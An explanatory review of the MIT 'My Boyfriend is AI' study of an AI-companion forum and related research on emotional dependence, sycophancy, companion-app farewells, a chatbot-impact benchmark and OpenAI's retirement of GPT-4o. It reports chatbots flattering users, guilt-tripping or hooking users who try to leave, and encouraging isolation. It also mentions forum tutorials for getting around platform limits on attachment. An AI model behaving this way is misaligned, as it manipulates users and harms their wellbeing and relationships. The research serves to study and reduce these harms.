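# Design and policy recommendations from the "My Boyfriend is AI" study

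## What the study found and what its authors recommended

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person treats as a friend or partner. Some people use an app sold for companionship, such as Replika or Character.AI, while others grow attached to a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Adults in these relationships meet on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which had more than 27,000 members by September 2025. They introduce their partners, share AI-generated couple portraits, trade technical advice, and grieve when a software update changes a companion's personality.

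That month six researchers at the MIT Media Lab, including Pataranutaporn and Albrecht, released *My Boyfriend is AI*, the first large-scale computational analysis of the forum. They describe what members write about and recommend that developers guard against manipulation and unhealthy dependence, and take care when they change a model. They also recommend that policymakers regulate harmful conduct without banning companions or treating the people who use them as ill.

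The study has six authors. The first is Pat Pataranutaporn, an assistant professor, and the last is Pattie Maes, a professor of media technology. The other four, Sheer Karny, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok, Constanze Albrecht and Auren Liu, are graduate students. All six made the recommendations, and Albrecht's public remarks cover less ground. In September 2025, Rhiannon Williams quoted her on how the relationships begin in the MIT Technology Review article *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot*. Albrecht said that the emotional intelligence of chatbots is good enough to "trick" people who only want information into forming a bond, and that "it could happen to all of us who interact with the system normally". The study cannot support that last remark, because it includes nobody who used a chatbot without forming a bond.

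Albrecht spoke again in May 2026 on the podcast *Mostly Human*, in an episode transcribed as StationLM's *My AI Boyfriend* (2026). She put most weight on personalization, saying that members feel the chatbot supports them unconditionally and never judges them. She also criticized sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. She thought many people had not rebuilt close ties after the pandemic. On regulation, she said only that nobody yet knows how to handle systems that adapt to each user and change daily, and that finding out would take trial and error. On the same episode, Pataranutaporn and Jennifer Pfister, who manages the lab's research program on AI and people, called for "nutrition labels" rating chatbots on their psychological effects. The 2025 recommendations did not include such labels.

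Williams reported that the paper was then under peer review, but no reviewed version seems to have followed. In July 2026, the Media Lab's publication page for *My Boyfriend is AI* still listed no journal or conference, so the preprint's recommendations are the only ones to assess.

### How the researchers read the forum

Reddit gives researchers automated access only to top-ranked posts. The team collected 1,506 of them, written between December 2024 and August 2025, and analyzed them in two ways.

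For the exploratory part, software converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm then grouped neighboring posts by theme, assigning each post to exactly one group. The researchers settled on six groups using the elbow method, which means adding groups until one more barely improves the fit. Couple photos made up 19.85% of posts, talk about ChatGPT 18.33%, dating and romance 17.00%, coping with model updates and loss 16.73%, introductions of partners 16.47%, and community support 11.62%.

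For the quantitative analysis, the team built 19 classifiers on a language model. Each labeled every post on one question, such as which platform it mentions, what harm it reports or how the relationship began. To check the labels, the researchers ran a second model over the posts, and the two models agreed only moderately. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters order items identically and 0 when their orderings are unrelated, was 0.516. The Jaccard index, which is the share of labels assigned by either model that both assigned, was 0.506. Substantial mislabeling would not overturn ChatGPT's lead over Replika, but it might overturn a finding based on 2 or 3 percent of posts.

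The table gives the figures on which the recommendations lean. The counts follow from the percentages and the total of 1,506.

| Finding | Share of all posts | Approximate number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship began unintentionally | 10.2% | 154 |
| Person deliberately sought a companion | 6.5% | 98 |
| Companion runs on ChatGPT or another OpenAI system | 36.7% | 553 |
| Companion runs on Character.AI | 2.6% | 39 |
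| Companion runs on Replika | 1.6% | 24 |
| Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% | 143 |
| Concern about emotional manipulation by companies | 2.3% | 35 |
| Model updates and loss as the main theme | 16.73% | 252 |
| Clear net benefit to the person's life | 25.4% | 383 |
| Clear net harm to the person's life | 3.0% | 45 |

These percentages are shares of posts, not of people, and most posts don't address most of the questions. For example, the finding that relationships tend to begin by accident rests on the 16.7% of posts, about 252, that describe how the relationship started. Of those, 61% describe an unintended start, which is 10.2% of all posts. If each post represents one relationship, the true share of accidental starts could be anywhere from 10.2%, if the writers of the other 1,254 posts all went looking for a companion, to 93.5%, if none of them did.

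The 10.2% figure counts posts, not people, and only 6.6 points of it concern productivity; entertainment and curiosity account for most of the rest. In the StationLM transcript, the podcast's host, Laurie Segall, misstates it as over 10% of people developing feelings by accident while using AI for productivity. The 61% figure also needs to be read with care. Pataranutaporn and colleagues observe that newcomers typically introduce themselves by stressing that they never sought an AI partner, which presents them as rational people who happened upon love. Someone who did look for an AI partner therefore has some reason not to say so.

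The comparison of benefit with harm has the same gap. The classifier found enough to judge the net effect on a person's life in 30.7% of posts, and it rated about 83% of those as beneficial and 10% as harmful. These ratings are a model's judgments based on the wording of the posts. "My Boyfriend is AI" also states in its overview that 71.0% of users report no negative effects and that 72.1% are single. In its detailed results, however, 71.0% is the share of posts that mention no harm, and 72.1% is the share from people who are single or do not mention a human partner. A married user who posts only a portrait of a companion would fall into both groups.

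The sample skews toward positive accounts. It consists of popular posts, which are the ones other members liked, in a forum that openly welcomes favorable accounts, and people who gave up on their companions have mostly stopped writing there. The forum admits only adults, so the study provides no evidence about teenagers. Members post under pseudonyms, so the researchers don't know who they are. Without a comparison group, the posts cannot show whether companions made people better or worse off, or whether people who were already improving or already in trouble were drawn to them. The authors acknowledge these limits, but elsewhere they state that the risks concentrate among vulnerable populations. Individual posts can suggest this pattern, but the study cannot establish it without demographic data.

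### What the authors ask of developers

The most concrete request is for continuity preservation, the authors' term for ways to keep a chatbot's personality and memory stable when the underlying model changes. They compare members' reactions to such changes with bereavement, and conclude that developers bear some responsibility for the emotional stability of people who form attachments to their products. They do not say what developers should build, but members' workarounds suggest some possibilities. Members save conversations as files, have the companion describe its style and paste the description into a new model's settings, or keep up a small daily ritual across versions.

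One of the study's better-supported findings is that updates cause distress. About 252 posts have updates and loss as their main theme, and some 68 of those describe rupture or mourning. One member wrote of applying for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to an older model. The timing probably raised the count, since collection ended in August 2025, the month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and many members felt they had lost someone. There is much less evidence for the proposed remedy, better continuity, because the posts can't show whether it would spare people grief or tie them more closely to a product that may one day close.

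"My Boyfriend is AI" also calls for safeguards against dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices against their own interest. Its examples are love-bombing (winning someone over with a flood of affection), deliberately creating dependence, and encouraging people to withdraw from others. The authors want researchers to develop ways to detect these patterns and companies to prevent them before regulators have to react. The forum provides little evidence of such manipulation. Around 35 posts mention manipulation by companies, and some of those express fears about the future, such as rising prices or advertising in a companion's replies. One member described a model that suddenly began pushing for flirtation and touch. Otherwise, the authors rely on other researchers' catalog of harmful companion behavior. The low count does not show that manipulation is rare, because people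 being manipulated may see only devotion, and a forum for happy couples is a poor place to look for it.

Both requests are part of a broader one, that designers of conversational AI should offer meaningful support while avoiding patterns that promote unhealthy dependence or social withdrawal. The evidence for it is the 9.5% of posts that the classifier labeled as dependence or addiction and the 4.3% that describe avoiding human relationships. The dependence label is loose because it covers both panic at the thought of losing a companion and sorrow after an actual loss, and sorrow alone does not prove that an attachment is harmful. Experiments are better suited to testing whether it is.

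The exact figures are uncertain, but many of these relationships began unintentionally and a large share involved ChatGPT. This suggests that safeguards limited to apps sold as companions would miss people who become attached to a chatbot while using it for something else, such as help with an art project.

### What they ask of policymakers

Pataranutaporn and colleagues prefer rules against specific harmful conduct by chatbots or their makers, which they call behavioral regulation, to bans on the technology. Lawmakers might prohibit deliberately creating dependence, exploiting vulnerable users, and interacting manipulatively. The researchers think blanket restrictions would take away real therapeutic benefits and leave the harmful conduct untouched. They had in mind California's companion chatbot bill, which was still a proposal when they wrote.

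"My Boyfriend is AI" bases its recommendations on the view that the same system can help one person and hurt another, depending on its implementation, the user and the setting. Accounts in the posts do vary. One member was a week into tapering off alcohol and credited a companion, while another felt ashamed and empty. But the study did not compare implementations or settings, so it cannot show which of them made the difference. Going from varied outcomes to rules about conduct is a policy judgment, though a sensible one. Someone who favors tighter limits could accept every number in the paper and still point out that its data leave out minors and people who quit.

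The authors add that policy should address why people turn to artificial relationships when human support fails them. Some evidence supports this focus. Members report reduced loneliness in 12.2% of posts and value support that is always available in 11.9%, and several compare their companions favorably with therapists. But better human support might do little for other members, who insist that they have families, friends and satisfying jobs and love their AI anyway.

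"My Boyfriend is AI" also suggests that lawmakers learn from the forum's self-government and let user communities set their own rules, subject to general protections. The forum's moderators ban debates about whether AI is sentient, require content warnings, and require posts outside designated threads to be at least 95% human-written. These rules clearly shape the discussion, but the study did not measure whether they protect anyone. Members seek validation in 28.5% of posts and warn one another about risks in 1.9%.

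### What they ask for users and communities

The authors recommend user education that covers informed consent and the signs of a healthy relationship, and that encourages people to keep up human ties. They also recommend formalizing the help that experienced community members already give newcomers, without handing control to outsiders. They ask that any protective measure not treat these relationships as pathological.

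That last request is based on members repeatedly saying that they chose their companions freely, and on their accounts of the harm that came from telling others about them. About 2.1% of posts describe damage to relations with family or friends, including one from a member whose closest relatives reacted as if the writer had gone mad. These accounts show that stigma hurts some people, but not how common it is.

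Peer support has broader backing in the data, since 18.6% of posts offer help to others. But much of that help is technical, and some of it works against the authors' other aims, such as experienced members' tutorials on getting around platforms' limits on emotional attachment. A formal network of such advisers could spread sensible advice about boundaries or, just as easily, instructions for switching off safeguards. The forum also struggles to help members in danger. One member, who relied on a companion to hold off suicide and self-harm, admitted to perhaps coming there "seeking the echo chamber" after people elsewhere stopped listening.

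### Whether other Reddit communities look the same

A later study, *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026), allows a partial check on the MIT team's findings. It used three language models to code 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Only 424 came from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and a small related forum. Although the search terms favored words of attachment such as "soulmate", just 45% of the posts concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot. Of those, 33% expressed positive emotion, 18% negative and 16% a mixture. Positive posts outnumbered negative ones by a little under two to one. In the MIT study, reports of benefit outnumbered reports of harm by more than eight to one, and 2.4% were mixed. The comparison is limited because Fabes measured emotion in a post while the MIT team measured net effect on a life, and the coders in Fabes agreed only moderately. Still, the gap is what one would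 expect if the MIT sample had filtered out much of the ambivalence.

The two studies support each other on continuity. Fabes found that 21% of posts about a writer's own bot dealt with memory, personality change or moving to another platform, and that negative emotion was more common in these posts than in those on any other topic. Since the posts came from several products and had no date limit, the distress cannot be only an effect of one month's events at OpenAI.

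*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) reports even less positive findings. Chang and colleagues filtered 1.38 million Reddit posts from 2017 to August 2025 down to 3,292 in which people disclosed a romantic relationship with an AI. Of these, 31% were about technical issues, 26% about platform rules and moderation, and 20% about risky or unwanted behavior by bots, while 6% were plainly affectionate. The odds that a post was about platform governance rose by about 36% annually, while the odds that it was plainly affectionate fell by 30%. Chang and colleagues presented the work at a conference on conversational interfaces in July 2026, and unlike the MIT paper, it has appeared in published proceedings.

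Some of this contrast arises because each post received only one label. A post from a user who calls a Replika companion "my wife" and asks how to make her more lifelike appears under technical issues. The posts on unwanted behavior include accounts of unsolicited sexual advances and of bots that shame their users or profess obsession after a short absence. These posts support the MIT authors' call for safeguards better than their own 35 posts do, at least for companion apps, though the category also includes ordinary failures such as forgotten names.

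The finding that ChatGPT dominates generalizes less well to other communities. Five subreddits devoted to Replika and Character.AI supplied 93.6% of the posts that Chang and colleagues analyzed, which fits the MIT team's caution that users of other products may gather elsewhere. The 36.7% figure describes one forum and is not a reliable measure of market share. Still, the shift toward general-purpose chatbots may be real. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), a University of Toronto study, also describes them as gaining popularity for emotional support and companionship.

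Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026), in *Gendered Pathways in AI Companionship*, followed more than 3,000 highly engaged members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI across the rest of Reddit. They found that toxicity was generally low, but higher among the nearly 16% who also take part in gender-focused forums. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) covers teenagers, the age group that the MIT study excludes. It draws accounts of their overreliance on companions from 59 subreddits, out of 260 searched.

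In later work, Chang and colleagues agree that lost memories and abrupt changes hurt people, and they favor advance notice and gradual transitions. But they warn that a companion with a longer memory may deepen attachment, increase reliance on it for emotional regulation and make an eventual loss worse, so they suggest memory that users can adjust. The MIT authors ask for continuity without mentioning that it might increase the dependence they want developers to prevent.

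## Should chatbot makers prevent emotional dependence?

The recommendations in "My Boyfriend is AI" leave open whether emotional dependence is harmful in itself or only when the relationship is toxic. Linnea Laestadius, a University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee researcher who has studied dependence on Replika, raised this question when the paper appeared. If dependence itself is harmful, makers have reason to restrain even a kind and honest chatbot. If it is harmful only in toxic relationships, they should remove the manipulation and leave devoted users alone.

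Emotional dependence here means an attachment to a chatbot so strong that the person struggles to do without it or is harmed by it. The best argument for treating it as a harm in itself is that a dependent user loses the main protection against a bad companion, which is the ability to leave. If the company raises the price, changes the personality or closes the service, the user has little choice but to accept it. Users' assurances that they are fine also become weaker evidence, since people can keep wanting things that no longer do them much good. Cathy Fang, who led a trial of ChatGPT use at MIT, raised another worry in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025). She said that a chatbot user meets only the bot, whereas people who game or use social media still meet other people there.

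One argument against preventing dependence is that people also depend on spouses, friends and therapists, and few would call those attachments mistakes because losing them hurts. For someone with few people to turn to, a chatbot that holds back may take away a comfort without replacing it. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, says that AI companions can make people happier and help them build new connections. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but a 2024 study described in AI Frontiers also found that companions relieved loneliness, at least in the short term.

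Pataranutaporn and colleagues lean toward the second answer. They object to "unhealthy" dependence and want to keep the benefits that users report, but do not explain how a developer would distinguish it from healthy dependence. Their figure of 9.5% of posts is too loosely defined to make that distinction. A more useful test is whether attachment grows without further benefit to the person, which experiments can measure.

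### How a product can foster dependence

Developers commonly ask people which of a model's replies they prefer, then train the model to produce more replies like those. People tend to prefer replies that take their side, so this training can make the model sycophantic without anyone intending it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or illegal conduct.

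In an experiment reported in an earlier version of the paper, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told either to justify the user's actions or to condemn them. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings will make it more sycophantic.

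"Dependence" in that title means trust and an intention to return, measured after one session, which falls short of emotional dependence. The comparison model was also instructed to find fault, so a neutral adviser might have produced smaller differences. The experiment does provide good evidence for the point about incentives, that people reward a chatbot for behavior that serves them badly.

Revenue adds to the problem because companion apps earn more from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising when users stay. This encourages engagement-optimized design, which means building or training a product to maximize how long or how often people use it. Even a company that didn't intend to make its chatbot clingy has little reason to change it if the clinginess keeps customers.

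The best experimental evidence so far gives only weak support to the idea that memory and personalization, which Albrecht stressed on the podcast, deepen the bond further. The reasoning is that a chatbot that knows someone's history feels more like a friend and is harder to replace. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some participants a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations and others one without. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Over four weeks, memory had no effect on how engaging they found the chatbot or on their wellbeing, and only slight effects elsewhere, such as making it seem about three points more like a friend on a 100-point scale. A month may be too short for a shared history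 to matter.

Part of the bond also comes from the users themselves. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions chatted once a week with a generic chatbot. From the third week, they began to see it more as they saw their own companions. Removing features designed for companionship may not prevent attachment in people who already have AI companions.

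Makers need to know which of these causes is responsible, because the remedies differ. If a company has instructed its chatbot to plead with users not to leave, it can delete the instruction, and a regulator can forbid such instructions. If the pleading emerged from training on user approval, the developer has to change what the training rewards and test the new model before release.

### Attachment without benefit

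Kirk and colleagues ran a trial mainly to learn what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship, with memory as a side question. They made five versions of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. The warmest joked, professed emotions and claimed life experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

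In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. But sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, did not fade. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions also wanted AI companionship more in the future, but their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to the distant ones.

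About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. Some of them had talked to the cold versions, so warmth cannot explain all of these cases. The researchers estimate that one additional person shows the pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one. The estimate rises to one additional person for every 11 when people also use the relationship-seeking chatbot for emotional conversations.

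This is the strongest evidence that a chatbot can foster dependence without being cruel or deceptive, and without benefiting the user much. But the effect was mild. A few points of sadness on a questionnaire are much less serious than being unable to cope, and the trial found no average harm to wellbeing from relationship-seeking. It studied the general public, so it provides little evidence about people in crisis.

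Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put people off. The median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to that peak, and models were getting warmer each year. If developers ruled out only the most extravagant declarations of love, they would therefore miss the range of warmth in which people became most attached. The trial's opening survey also supports the forum evidence that attachment extends well beyond companion apps. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and 68% of those had used general-purpose chatbots.

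### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other large trial. Its eleven authors include four OpenAI employees and three of the six researchers who wrote "My Boyfriend is AI". The team asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

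People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Fang told AI Frontiers that it was still unclear which caused which. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and average use was only about five minutes a day.

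The randomized comparisons are more informative, and they give mixed evidence on whether emotional design creates dependence. At equal levels of use, people with the expressive voice ended up less dependent than people who typed. People given personal topics ended up less dependent than those who chose their own. These differences were small, about a tenth of a point or less on a five-point scale. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that emotional conversations increased reliance compared with political ones. But their measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, which people have more chances to do when they discuss their own lives. Neither trial supports a simple rule that chatbots should avoid emotional conversations.

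### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

The evidence of manipulation is much clearer in companion apps. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye across five of the apps to be manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31.0% and Character.AI at 26.5%. Companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, claimed to be hurt, or role-played grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

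The rates in those five apps are much higher than the 2.3% of forum posts that mention manipulation by companies, though the two figures measure different things.

To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, all of which kept people in the chat longer. The most effective was a hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who received it sent another 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.2 after a neutral farewell, and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. They stayed out of curiosity, and several of the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to argue, but enjoyment explained none of the effect.

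An extra minute of chat does not establish dependence, and nobody followed these participants afterward. Still, the finding supports the request in "My Boyfriend is AI" that companies prevent dark patterns, because the tactics override a choice the user has already made and offer no pleasure in return. Market pressure is unlikely to stop companies from using them. In another experiment with 1,137 people, needy and coercive farewells made participants more inclined to abandon the app. The curiosity hook, which had kept people chatting longest, did not, and it lost the company almost no goodwill.

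De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether companies designed this behavior or it emerged from training. On Character.AI, it could also come from the users who write the characters. Whatever the cause, a company can run the same test on its own product, and the Flourish result shows that a companion app can let users leave without this behavior.

### Turning the proposal into a test

"My Boyfriend is AI" called for a kind of tool that all six of its authors have since helped build. In October 2026, they and 14 colleagues released a benchmark that scores chatbots on how they treat people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) defines 809 metrics, each describing one behavior that a model should show or avoid. For every metric, a language model writes three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet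 5 then plays the user for up to six turns and tries to draw out a failure, and GPT-5.6 Luna judges from the transcript whether the behavior occurred. Testing ten models produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1%.

The models did worse on emotional dependence. Across 12 harmful behaviors, such as professing love, asking for secrets or undermining the user's other relationships, they avoided the behavior only 35.0% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, did so 59.7% of the time. The table shows some individual results on dependence, flattery and relationships. Each metric was tested in 60 conversations, so one conversation changes a score by about 1.7 percentage points.

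| Behavior | Share of conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| Coaches the user to set boundaries and confide in trusted people | 93.3% |
| Avoids excessive flattery and praise | 36.7% |
| Avoids encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
| Avoids pet names and endearments | 13.3% |
| Avoids inviting the user to continue or come back | 1.7% |

The first row shows that a model can give good advice about human relationships and still compete with them. In one conversation, Gemini 3.7 Flash acknowledged that it lacked human empathy, but under pressure it described itself as a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation". The test in the last row may be harsher than it looks, since a judge could fail a model for an ordinary offer of further help. Pass rates on harmful behaviors affecting social relationships ranged from 17.3% to 83.3% across models, which suggests that much of this behavior is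 avoidable.

The percentages come from simulated users who were trying to cause failures, so they do not show how often these things happen in ordinary use. Expert reviewers judged that the simulated users applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of sampled conversations. More importantly, a simulated user cannot become attached, lose sleep or stop seeing friends. ImpactBench can detect behavior that might foster dependence, but only studies of real people can show whether it does. The tests were also run on the models directly, without the memory and safeguards of finished products, and included no companion apps.

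Using a model as the judge adds uncertainty. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases compared, but that figure appears to cover only four metrics, none of them from the emotional dependence set. The models that served as judge and simulated user were also among the ten tested. Claude Sonnet 5 scored best on avoiding dependence in conversations where another copy of it played the user, which may have helped its score.

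ImpactBench also provides the "nutrition labels" that Pataranutaporn and Pfister called for on the podcast. Each label gives a model letter grades, which users can trace to the underlying tests. In the published example, GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− for avoiding sycophancy and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a B, but there is no grade for emotional dependence, which someone choosing a chatbot to confide in would need most.

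### What makers could change

Companies have so far found it easier to respond to emergencies than to emotional attachment. After a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Character.AI began directing users who mention suicide to a crisis line and offering parents emails about their child's use, AI Frontiers reported in May 2025. Those steps may save lives, but they don't prevent a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult user to stay.

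Removing manipulative farewells is the easiest first step, because users would lose nothing they value. Changing the training is harder, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that developers could use ratings collected after several weeks. Participants gradually came to like the distant versions more, so these later ratings would favor relationship-seeking less than the first-impression ratings developers typically use. Some providers now let users choose between a warm and a professional tone. This respects users' preferences, but the same trial suggests that using a warm chatbot for a month can increase the desire for one.

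Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, and encourage that person to see other people. The encouragement seems sensible, but the distance is riskier, because among the heaviest users in their trial, a neutral, professional voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than text was. A chatbot that becomes distant from the people who rely on it most could hurt them in much the same way as a badly handled update.

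## How should companies change or retire a chatbot people are attached to?

A companion's personality depends on several things, and the company can usually change all of them. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, shape how it writes and reacts. System instructions, which users normally don't see, set its tone and limits. Stored memory supplies names and shared history, and safety filters can block a reply or pass the conversation to another model. After an update, a person may find that the companion's name and saved chats are the same but its replies feel unfamiliar.

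Users can bring to another chatbot only what they can write down or download, such as old conversations, a description of the character and their custom instructions. A model with different weights will respond differently to the same text. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers avoid this problem because no company can update it without their consent. Such users are rare on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where Pataranutaporn and colleagues found local or open-source models in 1.3% of posts.

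A companion can also change while the product keeps its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on April 25, 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began reversing it three days later. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that after Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users called their companions "cold," "hollow" and "lobotomized". It also describes users holding digital funerals when the Soulmate app closed later that year.

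The 2025 MIT study recommends that companies preserve the companion, which is also what the users who campaigned for GPT-4o want. The 2026 follow-up from the same lab favors designing a good ending. OpenAI has argued that its newer models are safer for people who might become too reliant on a chatbot, which is a reason to move everyone to them. These aims conflict because keeping a companion unchanged spares people grief but may prolong the dependence that safeguards are meant to prevent.

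### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

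People who chose the restored GPT-4o did not always get their answers from it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that could send individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. The switch could therefore happen in the middle of an intimate conversation. In late October, Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

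That promise lasted about three months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons: newer models had improved in personality and creative work, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share could still amount to hundreds of thousands of people, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. The share was low partly because OpenAI limited GPT-4o to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

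OpenAI had said that feedback about GPT-4o shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, so anyone who had moved a companion to that model in February had to move it again within a month. GPT-4o was still available through the API, the service developers use to access OpenAI's models, but only in an older form. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the later version from the API on February 17, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the most recent one available.

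### What the protesters wanted

Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described practical reliance on it, for example in creative work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each, so these percentages describe a small group of committed campaigners.

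Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Grief and attachment language showed no significant link to lost choice. The difference was largest among posts with coercive words such as "forced". About half of these made claims about rights, though there were only 31 such posts. Complaining of being forced into something is already close to talking about rights, so the link may partly reflect how people phrase complaints. Still, the result suggests that offering a choice might reduce anger but do little for grief.

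The second withdrawal is a rough test of whether notice helps. OpenAI gave no real warning in August and two weeks' warning in January, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement. Users had more reason to protest the second time, since the removal looked permanent and the campaign already existed. Two weeks' notice evidently didn't prevent a backlash, though it may have helped some people prepare.

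Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used the language model GPT-4o mini to classify them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 30.6% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29.3% users' rights. The table shows what people asked for in the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand. A post could make more than one demand.

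| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Explain decisions and take responsibility for them | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop altering the model's behavior, for example by switching models | 20.9% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 19.8% |
| Provide fair notice and adequate replacements | 11.6% |
| Preserve old models or let people run them independently | 3.5% |
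| Compensate users | 1.1% |

These figures are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the classification of reasons, not demands, using 200 posts and one human coder. Everyone in the sample had used a campaign hashtag, so the figures don't measure how many ChatGPT users wanted GPT-4o back.

Both studies raise a difficulty for the continuity preservation that "My Boyfriend is AI" proposes. This could mean moving memories and a character description into a new model, as some members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI do, but many #keep4o users would not have accepted that. One, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai found few stories of people moving a companion elsewhere, and only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. For people who identify the companion with the model, continuity requires the company to keep running the old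 model.

The case for changing or retiring a chatbot carefully is strongest when the company encouraged the attachment. Lai argues that a company that deliberately gives its product a companion-like personality takes on obligations about how the relationship ends. Some users also believe they owe the model their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide and led him to repair his relationship with his parents.

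### The safety case for replacing GPT-4o

OpenAI's retirement announcement did not mention safety as a reason, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also cited the difficulty of containing GPT-4o's potential for harm. By then, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The Human Line Project, a support group, said that most of the roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model for about 15 months, so it would probably appear in many such cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

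OpenAI's own tests provide more direct evidence. *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that, after a further update, experts found 39% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations.

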